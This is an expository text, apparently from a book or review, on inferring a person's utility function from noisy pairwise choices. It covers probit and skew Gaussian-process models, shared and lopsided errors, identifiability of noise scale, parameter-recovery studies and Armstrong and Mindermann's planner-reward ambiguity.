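### Random errors and the skewed posterior

Under the probit rule, an answer makes some utilities less likely without excluding any. Let g be the gap u(20) − u(18), and suppose that its prior is normal with mean zero and standard deviation η. If Alice picks 20, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of that pick, Φ(g/σ), and divides by the average chance, which is one half:

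$$p(g \mid \text{20 chosen}) = \frac{2}{\eta}\,\varphi\left(\frac{g}{\eta}\right)\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The result is a *skew-normal* distribution, a lopsided bell curve that leans towards positive gaps. It is almost the upper half of the prior when σ is tiny and almost the whole prior when σ is huge, because such an erratic choice tells us little. The probability that Alice really prefers 20 is ½ + arctan(η/σ)/π.

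With the kernel from the first experiment, η is 1.09. The table gives the probability that she prefers 20 after one or two answers.

| Noise model | One pick of 20 | Two picks of 20 | One pick of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | Undefined |
| Probit, σ = 0.1 | 97% | 99% | 50% |
| Probit, σ = 1 | 76% | 89% | 50% |

If Alice picks each temperature once, her answers don't settle which she prefers, but they do narrow the estimate of the gap between their utilities. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the gap falls from 1.09 to 0.69, because she would be unlikely to contradict herself about two temperatures that she values very differently. After a single pick of 20, the probability that she prefers 20 is 76%, but the probability that she will choose it next time is only 68%, because she may err when she chooses again.

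To extend this to many comparisons, we define z for each one as the utility advantage of the option Alice picked, plus her error in that comparison. Before the analyst sees the answers, the utilities and the z's are jointly normal. The answers add only the information that every z is positive, so they put hard limits on the z's but not on the utilities. If Alice picks 20 over 18 and then 18 over 20, the two z's are g + ε₁ and −g + ε₂. Both can be positive because the errors can differ, so a contradictory record has nonzero probability and Bayes' rule still works.

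A distribution over functions built in this way is a *skew Gaussian process*. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems*, prove that the posterior has exactly this form for a Gaussian-process prior and a probit likelihood. Each sample from it is the sum of a normal part and a part that depends on the truncated z's. The z's don't depend on which temperatures the analyst wants predictions for, so she can draw them once and reuse them for new temperatures. The logit rule has no such exact formula, even though its curve is nearly the same as the probit curve.

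Benavoli and Azzimonti test the probit model on the record they generated with σ = 0.05, which has the two wrong answers. The utility gap in both was at most 0.025, half of σ, so each answer had at least a 31% chance of being wrong. After 19 answers, the order of 20 and 18 is still uncertain, but after 40 answers the probability that Alice prefers 20 is again close to 1. They report that the model also does well with σ = 0.2, which produces many more errors.

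Benavoli and Azzimonti defend the common practice of using the probit model even for people known to be consistent, because the probit rule approaches error-free choice as σ shrinks. The analyst loses little if the person is consistent and avoids an undefined result if not. But in all these simulations the errors followed the rule that the model assumed, so the results show that the method can recover a utility function when the noise model is right.

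### Errors that belong to the options

The probit model gives Alice a new error in every comparison, but some errors persist across comparisons. If there was a draught on the day she tried 19 °C, her bad impression of that temperature could affect every comparison that includes it. Benavoli and Azzimonti represent this by giving each option x a single error, ε<sub>x</sub>, which stays the same in every comparison.

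For one comparison, this changes nothing except the factor √2 from the previous section. The difference appears when two comparisons share an option. Suppose that Alice picks x over y and x over z, and that each option's error has standard deviation s. For any particular value e of the error on x, the two picks are independent, so the analyst can multiply their probabilities. She must then average over all the values that e could have taken:

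$$P(x \text{ over } y \text{ and } z) = \int \Phi\left(\frac{u(x)+e-u(y)}{s}\right)\Phi\left(\frac{u(x)+e-u(z)}{s}\right)\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\left(\frac{e}{s}\right)de$$

Treating the comparisons as independent would mean averaging each Φ separately and then multiplying the averages, which gives a lower probability. Both factors rise with e, so the average of their product exceeds the product of their averages. For example, if all three options have equal utility, x has the highest noisy utility a third of the time, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities of one half gives a quarter.

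A shared error can also make the true probability of two choices lower than the product of their separate probabilities. If Alice picks x over y and y over z, a positive error on y makes the second choice more likely but the first less likely. With equal utilities, the true probability is one sixth, because x, y, z is one of six equally likely orders, while the product is still a quarter.

The discrepancy grows quickly with the number of comparisons. Suppose eleven temperatures are equally good. With shared errors, the chance that a given temperature beats the other ten is 1 in 11. An analyst who assumes independent errors calculates a chance of 1 in 1,024, and will take ten wins as very strong evidence that this temperature is better.

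To test the effect, Benavoli and Azzimonti draw one error for each of the 16 temperatures, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and generate Alice's answers for 80 of the 120 possible pairs, so each temperature appears in ten comparisons on average. When they fit both models to these answers, the model with independent errors fits the noise, so it gets the utility function wrong, and its uncertainty intervals are clearly too narrow. The model that allows for shared errors avoids these problems.

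Suppose 19 °C has a large negative error and loses most of its ten comparisons. Under the independent-error model, so many separate errors in the same direction would be very unlikely, so the model attributes the losses to Alice disliking 19. The shared-error model can explain them with one unlucky draw. It can attribute the losses to error because its kernel makes the utility of 19 similar to those of 18 and 20, while the errors on neighbouring temperatures are unrelated. The model therefore relies on smoothness to separate taste from error, and if Alice really did dislike 19 but nothing near it, the model would wrongly attribute part of her dislike to error. Asking about more pairs of the same 16 temperatures would not fix this, because the answers can reveal at most the order of the sums u(x) + ε<sub>x</sub>, not the separate values of u(x) and ε<sub>x</sub>.

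Like the error-free model, the shared-error model cannot account for a record that contains a contradiction, because fixed impressions cannot produce one. It suits a disturbance that lasts throughout the questioning, but someone who changes her answer to a repeated question must also have fresh errors. The test data contained shared errors by design, so the experiment measures the harm of ignoring them but not how common they are in people. If no option appears more than once, the shared-error model is equivalent to one with fresh errors for each question.

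### Computing the posterior

Even when the posterior has an exact formula, computing an average from it takes work, so researchers often use a simpler approximation. The one that needs the least computation is the single utility function with the highest posterior density, but it gives no measure of uncertainty. *Laplace's method*, which Chu and Ghahramani used, centres a normal distribution on that function and sets its width from how sharply the posterior curves there. *Expectation propagation* also produces a normal distribution, but tries to match the posterior's mean and variance.

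A single answer shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose Alice picks 20 over 18 once, with σ = 0.1 and the same prior as before.

| Method | Estimated gap | Standard deviation | Probability that she prefers 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 0.24 | None | None |
| Laplace | 0.24 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.86 | 0.66 | 90% |
| Exact posterior | 0.86 | 0.66 | 97% |

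The exact posterior rises steeply near zero and then falls slowly, so most of its probability lies to the right of its peak. Laplace's method uses only the posterior's shape around that peak. Expectation propagation gets the mean and spread right in this simple case, but its symmetrical curve still puts too much probability on negative gaps.

Tests with more data show similar faults. In *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020), Laplace's method puts probability in the wrong places, while expectation propagation usually covers the posterior better. Benavoli and colleagues compare the methods, using the same prior, on 45 preferences between 25 points. The true posterior is strongly skewed, and neither approximation reproduces it. They conclude that Laplace's method tends to understate uncertainty and expectation propagation to overstate it. According to *Towards Practical Preferential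 Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2023), normal approximations also mispredict the outcomes of comparisons.

These errors matter most when a program uses its uncertainty to decide what to ask next. In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020), a program searches for the best option by asking for comparisons, and it does much worse with Laplace's method than with the exact posterior, even when the prior is the same. Benavoli and colleagues report a related test on eight classification datasets, where the posterior has the same skewed form although the data are not preferences. The program starts with ten labelled examples and requests 90 more labels. The exact posterior gives the best accuracy on all eight datasets and is clearly ahead of expectation propagation on six. With Laplace's method, accuracy often doesn't improve at all, apparently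 because the program keeps requesting labels for the same examples.

Using the exact posterior takes more computing time than Laplace's method, though not always more than expectation propagation, the better approximation. Benavoli and colleagues timed five methods on a laptop, on classification problems with 1,000 to 4,500 observations. Laplace's method was the fastest, and a general-purpose sampler was the slowest. Above about 2,200 observations, the sampler that exploits the posterior's skewed form was faster than expectation propagation. That sampler's running time still grows with the cube of the number of observations, so twice as many observations take about eight times as long. *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes* notes that sampling time can be a bottleneck even with an efficient sampler.

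Benavoli and Azzimonti sample the utilities but still use Laplace's approximation to choose the lengthscale, because the exact marginal likelihood is too hard to compute.

For a few dozen comparisons, as in Alice's case, sampling is the obvious choice. Larger problems require an approximation, because even 100 options make 4,950 pairs. *Variational* methods fit a simpler distribution, usually a normal one, and can summarise the utility function by its values at a limited number of points. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of comparisons, but a normal distribution loses the skewness. Using 800 such points, Benavoli and Azzimonti fit a model to 2.68 million preferences derived from 50 people's film ratings. It predicts 90% of the test preferences correctly, compared with 71% for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, a standard method for recommending products.

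### Extensions

Later work relaxes several of the assumptions made so far, for example by letting utility depend on context. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate Alice's rankings of a brownie, fruit cake and ice cream on 50 days of the year, and give each dessert its own utility function of the date. The learned functions rank the desserts correctly throughout the year. Because the data include the date, a switch from brownies in January to ice cream in June no longer looks like an error. Similarly, a record of Alice's activities would keep changes in her choice of room temperature from looking like errors.

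Another extension allows for people who weigh several criteria at once. Benavoli and Azzimonti showed a student three ellipses at a time and asked for those that were nearly circular and lined up with the axes. The student could pick more than one if the two criteria conflicted. From 160 such choices, a model with two utility functions learned to predict with 84% accuracy which ellipses the student would pick or reject. Most of its mistakes involved ellipses that were nearly equal on both criteria, and the student often chose wrongly in those cases too.

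Some researchers do without a utility function altogether. In 2010, Tapio Pahikkala and colleagues proposed a kernel that describes the strength of preference between two options and permits true cycles. Siu Lun Chau and colleagues used it in 2022 in a Gaussian-process model, which can represent someone who consistently prefers 20 to 18, 18 to 16 and 16 to 20. Benavoli and Azzimonti object that it is more accurate and informative to model the causes of apparent irrationality, such as noise, limited discernment and conflicting aims, than to assume that a person is simply irrational.

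In a simulation used to support the utility-based approach, Alice compares combinations of temperature and humidity. After 130 comparisons, the utility-based model predicts 95% of new answers correctly, while an ordinary Gaussian-process classifier and a small neural network predict 86% and 85%. When two known answers imply a third by transitivity, the utility-based model always predicts the third correctly, and the other two methods do so 94% of the time. But the simulated Alice has a utility function, so the test favours models that assume one. The test also leaves out the kernel that permits cycles, so it provides little evidence about people whose preferences really are circular.

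A 2024 model by Sinaga and colleagues drops the assumption that the errors have the same variance everywhere. Benavoli and Azzimonti similarly give each of three income groups among the Montreal–Toronto travellers its own kernel variance, which raises accuracy from 86% to 88%. They suggest that the groups may differ in which utilities they regard as close, but the probit rule depends only on the ratio of utility to noise, so the groups may just as well differ in how often they err.

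## What choices reveal when noise and utility are both unknown

More choices of the same kind would not show whether the income groups on the Montreal–Toronto route differ in their utilities or in how often they err. Whether choices can separate such explanations depends on what the analyst assumes about error. To set aside the problem of small samples, suppose Alice has compared every pair of temperatures so many times that the analyst knows exactly how often she picks each temperature over the other.

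| What the analyst assumes about Alice's errors | What her choices then determine |
|---|---|
| She makes none | The order of her utilities |
| They follow a fully known distribution | The size of every utility gap |
| They follow a distribution of known shape but unknown scale | Every gap as a multiple of the noise scale |
| They follow the same unknown distribution for every pair | The ratio of any two gaps, if there are enough options |
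| Their scale varies freely from pair to pair | The order |
| They vary freely and may be lopsided, but average zero | Nothing |

The assumptions get weaker from the second row down. The first row has the strongest assumption, that people never make mistakes, but it yields little because choices without mistakes don't show how close a decision was.

### No errors, or errors of a known kind

Suppose again that Alice's utilities for 16, 18 and 20 °C are 0, 0.6 and 1.2. If she never errs, her choices reveal only the order of these numbers, since their cubes, which are in the same order, would fit every choice equally well.

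If Alice errs and the analyst knows the curve F that turns gaps into probabilities, she can run it backwards:

$$u(x)-u(y) = F^{-1}\big(P(x \text{ over } y)\big)$$

Under the probit rule with σ = 1, for example, a choice frequency of 72.6% implies a utility gap of 0.6. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the gaps, so only the zero point remains undetermined. The same is true of the reward models that developers use to train language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model fixes the noise distribution in advance, so preferences determine the reward up to an additive constant.

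The analyst doesn't need every pair to test the assumed noise. The frequencies for 16 against 18 and for 18 against 20 each give a utility gap of 0.6, so Alice should pick 20 over 16 in 88.5% of trials. If she does so in only 80%, the assumed noise is wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence for it, since the matched logit curve predicts a similar rate, 87.5%.

### The unit disappears

Now suppose that the analyst knows the shape of the curve but not the noise scale. The trade-off in Alice's ten choices between 18 and 20 then extends to every pair of options, because for any positive number c,

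$$F\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{\sigma}\right) = F\left(\frac{c\,u(x)-c\,u(y)}{c\,\sigma}\right)$$

Alice's choices therefore determine only u/σ. Fang and colleagues prove that the same holds when each option has its own noise level. If Alice makes random errors, has a discernment threshold δ, and may answer "cannot tell", the frequencies of her three answers determine Δu/σ and δ/σ, but not Δu, δ or σ individually.

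In a Gaussian-process model the trade-off reappears between the variance of the kernel and the noise. Write the utility function as u = τf, where f has a prior variance of one. Under the probit rule, the chance that Alice picks x over y is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau\,[f(x)-f(y)]}{\sigma}\right)$$

The marginal likelihood averages products of such terms over f. The prior on f contains neither τ nor σ, so the marginal likelihood depends only on the ratio τ/σ. For example, a kernel with standard deviation 1 and noise of 0.1 gives every possible record the same probability as a kernel with standard deviation 10 and noise of 1. Maximizing the marginal likelihood therefore can't determine both τ and σ, because all pairs with the best ratio fit equally well.

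In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, by contrast, an analyst fitting a curve to thermometer readings can estimate both variances because the readings are in degrees. Alice's choices give the analyst only the sign of each noisy difference, and a sign has no units. The lengthscale doesn't have this problem, because it is measured in degrees on the thermostat.

### Measuring without knowing the curve

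An analyst who doesn't know the shape of F can still recover utilities up to a zero point and a unit, if the noise has a common shape and there are enough options. Suppose that Alice picks 17 °C over 16 °C 60% of the time. The experimenter raises the temperature until he finds one that she picks over 17 °C 60% of the time, then repeats the process from that temperature. Under common-shape noise, equal choice frequencies imply equal utility gaps, whatever the shape of F, so these temperatures are equally spaced in utility.

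To halve the spacing, he looks for a temperature between 16 and 17 that she picks over 16 exactly as often as she picks 17 over it. By repeating this, he can place every temperature on the utility scale as precisely as he likes. This also gives him the curve, because he can now observe how often she picks the better option when the two are one, two or ten steps apart.

Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which a utility function of this kind exists in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). There are two, which Ryan (2015) sets out in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*. The *quadruple condition* is that for any four options,

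$$P(a \text{ over } b) \ge P(a' \text{ over } b') \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(a \text{ over } a') \ge P(b \text{ over } b')$$

This condition must hold if choice probabilities rise with utility gaps, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(a′) − u(b′) is the same inequality as u(a) − u(a′) ≥ u(b) − u(b′). The other condition, *solvability*, ensures that the experimenter's search succeeds. If Alice picks a over b at least 60% of the time and a over c at most 60% of the time, there must be some option d such that she picks a over d exactly 60% of the time. The same must be true for every other percentage.

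Solvability is a reasonable assumption for a thermostat with a continuous dial, but not for three desserts. Assumptions about the shape of the noise matter most when there are few options. Suppose Alice picks fruit cake over a brownie 60% of the time, ice cream over fruit cake 70%, and ice cream over the brownie 80%. Utility gaps of 1 between the brownie and fruit cake and 2 between fruit cake and ice cream would explain this if the unknown noise curve passed through 60% at 1, 70% at 2 and 80% at 3. So would gaps of 1 and 10, if the curve instead reached 70% only at 10 and 80% at 11. The analyst can therefore tell which gap is larger but not by how much. An analyst who knew that the curve was normal could calculate the ratio of the gaps from the first two frequencies.

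Strong transitivity, the usual experimental test of common-shape noise, is weaker than the quadruple condition. Ryan constructs a chooser whose accuracy rises in proportion to the utility gap until it reaches 75%, then stays there. This chooser satisfies strong transitivity and solvability but violates the quadruple condition, because two temperatures of different utility can each be chosen over a third exactly 75% of the time. No rule under which accuracy always rises with the gap can describe this chooser. Passing the transitivity test is therefore not enough to justify Debreu's method, and people often fail it.

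### What the gaps measure

Even then, the recovered gaps may not show how much Alice cares. The philosopher Patrick Suppes hoped to base cardinal utility on choices, partly through choice frequencies. In *Choice-based cardinal utility* (2016), Baccelli and Mongin reconstruct his position and cautiously defend the project, but find it unclear whether he thought the gaps recovered from frequencies measured differences in preference.

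They also distinguish utility that is cardinal absolutely from utility that is cardinal only relative to a given format of representation. Their example is expected utility, whose square (if it is never negative) ranks lotteries equally well. Noisy choice provides another. Under the logit rule with β = 1, put v = e<sup>u</sup>, and the formula becomes

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{v(x)}{v(x)+v(y)}$$

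Alice's utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 become 1, 1.82 and 3.32. The gap between 18 and 20 is then nearly twice the gap between 16 and 18, although both sets of numbers describe the same choices. The two gaps are equal only if the analyst assumes that choice probabilities depend on differences rather than ratios of utilities.

A more practical worry is that people make few mistakes in some comparisons that hardly matter to them. Almost anyone would take $10.01 over $10 every time. Under common-shape noise, this reliability implies a large utility gap, so a cent would seem to matter more than two degrees in the living room. Ryan concedes that models of this type fail when one option is obviously better than another. The utility gaps they infer measure how reliably Alice tells two options apart, so the comparisons must be about equally hard for the gaps to indicate how much she cares.

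### Noise that varies between pairs

The natural response is to let every pair have its own noise scale, σ(x, y), while keeping the errors symmetric. Alice then still picks the better option more than half the time, so her choices determine the order of her utilities. They determine nothing else. Take any other function v with the same order as u, and set

$$\sigma'(x,y) = \sigma(x,y)\,\frac{v(x)-v(y)}{u(x)-u(y)}$$

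The fraction is positive because v and u rank x and y the same way. Dividing v's gaps by the new noise gives the same numbers as before, so every choice probability is unchanged. If x and y have equal utility, any noise level works. The table shows two explanations of the same record under the probit rule.

| Pair | Better option picked | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
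| 16 and 18 °C | 72.6% | Gap 0.6, noise 1 | Gap 0.6, noise 1 |
| 18 and 20 °C | 72.6% | Gap 0.6, noise 1 | Gap 5.4, noise 9 |
| 16 and 20 °C | 88.5% | Gap 1.2, noise 1 | Gap 6, noise 5 |

In the first, Alice gains equally from both pairs of degrees. In the second, she gains nine times as much from the second pair as from the first.

Restricting the noise recovers some of the lost information. Under the moderate utility model, noise must behave like a distance. This excludes the second explanation, because the direct distance from 18 to 20 would be 9, while the route through 16 would be only 1 + 5 = 6. If the second gap is k times the first, the noise in the three pairs must be in the proportions 1, k and (1 + k)/2. The distance rule then requires k ≤ 1 + (1 + k)/2, so k can be at most 3, and by the same argument at least a third. This range is too wide to measure the ratio of the gaps, but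 it gives more information than the order of the utilities alone.

Another restriction is to give each option, rather than each pair, its own independent noise. Five temperatures then have five utilities and five noise levels. Fixing a zero point and a unit leaves eight unknowns to estimate from ten pairs. Having more pairs than unknowns is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the equations have a single solution.

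If the options include gambles, a ranking of them can be enough to recover Alice's utility function, by the method of Ramsey and of von Neumann and Morgenstern. But the analyst must then assume that Alice ranks lotteries by their expected utility, and the evidence on this also depends on the noise model. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a reanalysis by David Buschena and David Zilberman, who found that a set of choices favoured rivals of expected utility theory when they assumed constant noise. When they let the noise vary, the rivals no longer did better on the same choices.

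### Lopsided errors

So far we have assumed that Alice's errors are symmetric, meaning that an error of a given size is as likely to favour one option as the other. Without this assumption, we can't infer the order of her utilities from her choices, even if her errors average zero.

Suppose that 20 °C is better for Alice than 18 °C by 0.1 units of utility. She tries 18 in a room that is usually sunny, which improves her impression of it by 0.5. One time in five the room is draughty instead, which worsens her impression by 2. The average error is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0. On sunny days 18 seems better by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so she picks it. On draughty days it seems worse by 2.1, so she picks 20. She therefore picks the worse temperature 80% of the time, however long the experiment lasts. An analyst who assumed probit errors would conclude that 18 was better by 0.84σ, where σ is the standard deviation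 of the assumed error in her comparison.

A similar construction works for any utility gap g in favour of x and any frequency p strictly between 0 and 1. Let the apparent advantage of x be a with probability p and −b otherwise, where a and b are positive and

$$p\,a-(1-p)\,b = g$$

If b is large enough, a positive a always exists. The errors then average zero and Alice picks x with frequency p, so the analyst cannot tell from the frequency alone whether x is better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove the same result for smooth error distributions and describe it as well known to specialists but rarely stated. They also show that the analyst can sometimes recover the ranking from response times.

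If the errors on the two options are independent and have the same distribution, the error on the difference is symmetric, even when each error is skewed, as Gumbel errors are. Common-shape noise is also symmetric, because the error in comparing x with y is the negative of the error in comparing y with x. Asymmetry arises only when different options have different kinds of error, as when one room has a draught and the other doesn't.

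Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this happens naturally. In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her utility for an amount m is m<sup>α</sup>, where α governs her attitude to risk and is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4 on each occasion. She takes the lottery when α exceeds 1, which is 40% of the time. Yet the lottery's utility, averaged over all occasions, is about 0.05 higher than the sure payment's, because she gains more by taking the lottery when α is above 1 than she would lose by taking it when α is below 1.

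That conclusion depends on how we scale utility across moods. The formula gives a payment of 1 the same utility in every mood. If we instead give the prize of 20 a utility of 1 in every mood, no choice changes, but the sure payment now has the higher average utility, by about 0.05. Averaging over moods, like adding up different people's utilities, requires a common unit, which choices don't provide. The draught example avoids this problem because Alice has a single utility function there, and the error is a mistake about it.

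Some economists avoid the question of a true average by describing a person as a mixture of complete rankings, one for each mood. Even unlimited choices from every possible set of options don't determine the mixture. Suppose that on half of all days Alice ranks 20 above 19 above 17 above 16, and on the other half 19 above 20 above 16 above 17. If we exchange the lower halves of the two rankings, so that 20 above 19 goes with 16 above 17, she still makes every choice exactly as often as before. But on a day when she is known to prefer 20 to 19, a heating program that can deliver only 16 or 17 should choose 17 under the first mixture and 16 under the second. In *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (2026), Caradonna and Turansick prove that two mixtures produce the same choices exactly when a finite sequence of simple swaps like this one turns one into the other.

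### From unlimited data to sixty choices

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility* that estimates from finite data may not approach the utility function as the data grow, even when unlimited data would determine it uniquely. For example, the functions u, u/2, u/3 and so on all rank the options the same way, but they approach a flat line, which ranks all options equally. Adding a constant to each function to keep its overall size fixed does not prevent this.

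Preferences can provably be recovered from choices between uncertain sums of money if people always prefer more money to less. Recovery remains possible when people err in almost any way, as long as the right choice stays more likely than the wrong one by some fixed margin. This condition is strict enough to exclude the probit and logit rules, under which the margin vanishes as two options approach each other in value.

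The likelihood commonly has a *ridge*, a line of very different explanations that all fit almost equally well. When Alice's utilities are unrestricted, the trade-off between u and σ is a perfectly level ridge. Analysts who study gambles often remove it by assuming that the utility of an amount m is m<sup>α</sup>, where α below 1 means a person avoids risk and α above 1 means they seek it. With the logit rule, this leaves two unknowns, α and β, which choices can in principle determine.

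In practice, different pairs of α and β often predict nearly the same choices. Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, take two questions from a commonly used set. The first offers A, which pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41, or B, which pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56. The second offers C, which pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47, or D, which pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45. A risk-averse person with α = 0.8 and β = 0.12 picks B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time. So does a risk-seeking person with α = 1.2 and β = 0.0188. The unrounded percentages differ so little that an experimenter would have to repeat each question more than ten thousand times to tell the two people apart reliably.

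The ridge exists because raising α stretches the whole utility scale. The risk-averse person values an even chance of 80 or 20 at about 48. If she can have a sure 46 instead, she takes the gamble 68% of the time with β = 1. The risk-seeking person values the same gamble at about 52. If his sure alternative is 50, the gap in money is again about 2, but with β = 1 he takes the gamble 99% of the time. His β would have to fall to 0.15 for him to take it 68% of the time, as she does.

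In a *parameter-recovery* study, researchers simulate people with known parameters and check whether the estimates match. Olschewski and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of 60 choices, with enough noise that about 80% of choices favoured the better gamble. They fitted the same model that had produced the choices.

| How the researchers picked the 60 questions | Average overestimate of β | Estimates of α wrong by more than 0.2 |
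|---|---|---|
| At random | Over 400% | 72% |
| At random, without plainly better or very unequal gambles | Over 100% | About 42% |
| So that every preference reverses at some α between 0.2 and 2.8 | About 40% | 17% |

With random questions, the estimates misclassified roughly 35% of the simulated people as avoiding risk when they sought it, or the reverse, and the estimates of α and β had a correlation of −0.68. Better questions made the estimates much more accurate but left the correlation about as strong. The noise model was correct by construction, so all these errors come from having too little data.

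Other models have similar problems. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, suggest that strong correlations between parameters are especially likely when a model combines a value function with a choice rule. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* recounts that loss aversion, a central idea of prospect theory, was hard to recover because it overlaps with another parameter that also describes how people treat losses.

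But the difficulty isn't universal. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, most estimates from a set of psychological tasks correlated above 0.6 with the values that generated the data, and many correlated above 0.75. The exception was a measure of reward sensitivity, at 0.46.

### When nobody errs

The estimate of β is especially unstable if the record contains no mistakes. Suppose Alice picks 20 over 18 ten times out of ten. Under the probit rule the likelihood is Φ(Δu/σ)<sup>10</sup>, which is 0.18 when the utility gap Δu equals the noise scale σ, 0.79 when it is twice σ, and 0.99 when it is three times σ. The likelihood keeps rising as this ratio grows, so no finite value maximizes it, and a program that searches for a maximum will report whatever large number it had reached when it stopped.

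The same thing happens with any number of options if some utility function fits every choice, because multiplying that function by a larger number always improves the fit. This can happen even if the person is not especially rational. Someone who picks the better option 72.6% of the time has a one in five chance of doing so five times in a row. Such streaks probably explain part of the overestimate of β in the simulations, where the highest estimates were twenty times the true value.

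A prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on which prior is chosen. With σ = 1 and a normal prior on the gap with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable gap after ten picks out of ten is 1.5. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 3.1. The ten choices are the same in both cases. They rule out a large gap in favour of 18 but give almost no information about how large the gap in favour of 20 might be.

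### Fixing the unit

Most analysts deal with the missing unit by setting σ, or β, to 1. This picks one point on the ridge and calls it the answer. A prior on σ is a gentler way of doing the same. Because the likelihood depends only on u/σ, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\sigma \mid u/\sigma,\ \text{choices}) = p(\sigma \mid u/\sigma)$$

Once the analyst knows the ratio, she can learn nothing more about the noise scale from Alice's choices. The analyst's posterior for σ may have a plausible mean and spread, but everything in it beyond the ratio comes from the prior.

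Setting σ = 1 does no harm for many purposes. If Alice's noise really is constant, it doesn't change the ranking of temperatures, the predicted frequency of any choice or the ratio of any two utility gaps. It doesn't affect decisions made on her behalf either, because the temperature with the highest expected utility doesn't depend on the unit of utility. If some of her options have a price, the analyst can also work out how much Alice would pay for two extra degrees, because dividing one utility gap by another cancels the noise scale.

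Comparisons between people are different, because setting σ = 1 for everyone assumes that everyone is equally noisy. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, point out that many of the models psychologists use to measure individual differences are identifiable only once their scale is fixed. Rescaling the utilities does not remove the assumption. Olschewski and colleagues rescaled each simulated person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the questions asked. This almost eliminated the correlation between α and β and greatly improved the estimates of β. But with the better sets of questions it made the estimates of α worse, and every estimate now depended on which gambles were in the set.

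Suppose a program sets the temperature of a hall that Alice shares with her neighbour, and their utilities have a common unit that the program can't observe. Alice prefers 20 °C to 18 °C by 1 and has a noise scale of 1, so she picks 20 in 84% of trials. Her neighbour prefers 18 by 2, but he answers carelessly, with a noise scale of 4, so he picks 18 in only 69%. If the program assumes a noise scale of 1 for both, it will infer that Alice prefers 20 by 1 and her neighbour prefers 18 by 0.5. It will then choose 20 to maximize total utility, although 18 would actually give the higher total. If it instead rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, it will find a tie. Both conventions fit the choices equally well, but assuming equal noise gives more weight to whoever answers more consistently, while rescaling gives everyone the same weight however little they care.

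## Why systematic error cannot be separated from preference by behaviour alone

So far Alice's errors have averaged zero, even the lopsided ones. Biases, such as the tendency to leave the office thermostats at their default setting, do not average to zero. An analyst who knows about a bias can include it in the noise model, but the choices alone may not be enough to reveal it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that choices alone are never enough to separate error from preference. They prove that if we assume nothing about how people err, any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences. They also argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't help.

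### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. Her *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each situation, higher for what she wants more, much as a utility function does. Her *planner* p turns the reward function into behaviour. It covers everything that lies between wanting and doing, including skill, habit, bias and random mistakes. If π is her behaviour, meaning a rule for what she does in each situation, then

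$$p(R) = \pi$$

In this setup, the observer knows far more than any real observer does. He knows the person's policy π completely, so he can already predict what she would do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching her. He only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced π.

Suppose Alice takes tea over coffee nine times in ten. Here are three explanations.

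| Alice's planner | Reward for tea minus reward for coffee | Chance that she takes tea | What to serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the higher reward, with logit noise (β = 1) | 2.2 | 90% | Tea |
| Goes for the lower reward, with the same noise | −2.2 | 90% | Coffee |
| Takes tea nine times in ten out of habit | 0 | 90% | Either |

All three explanations assign the same probability to any given record of Alice's choices, so watching her drink more cups can't change their relative odds. Almost everyone would dismiss the explanation that she seeks out the drink she likes less, but they would do so because of what they already believe about people, since her choices provide no evidence against it.

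The first theorem generalises the example. For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores R and always outputs π meets the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial.

If one possible Alice wants tea, another wants coffee, and both leave the same record of choices, an assistant that sees only the record must treat them the same way. Its chances of serving tea and of serving coffee add up to at most one, so it will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this bound for records of any length. If the right drink is worth one unit more than the wrong one, an assistant that tosses a coin loses half a unit on average, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt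 and colleagues to extend this result to whole courses of action. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out and under which the assistant loses at least half of the most it could lose.

### Watching her in more situations

Most ambiguities in reward learning are milder than the one between error and preference. Some don't matter to the person's choices, since changing the unit of utility doesn't change which option is better. Others disappear when the observer sees the person in new environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of how economists and computer scientists infer wants from behaviour, cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. But proofs of this kind assume that the planner is known.

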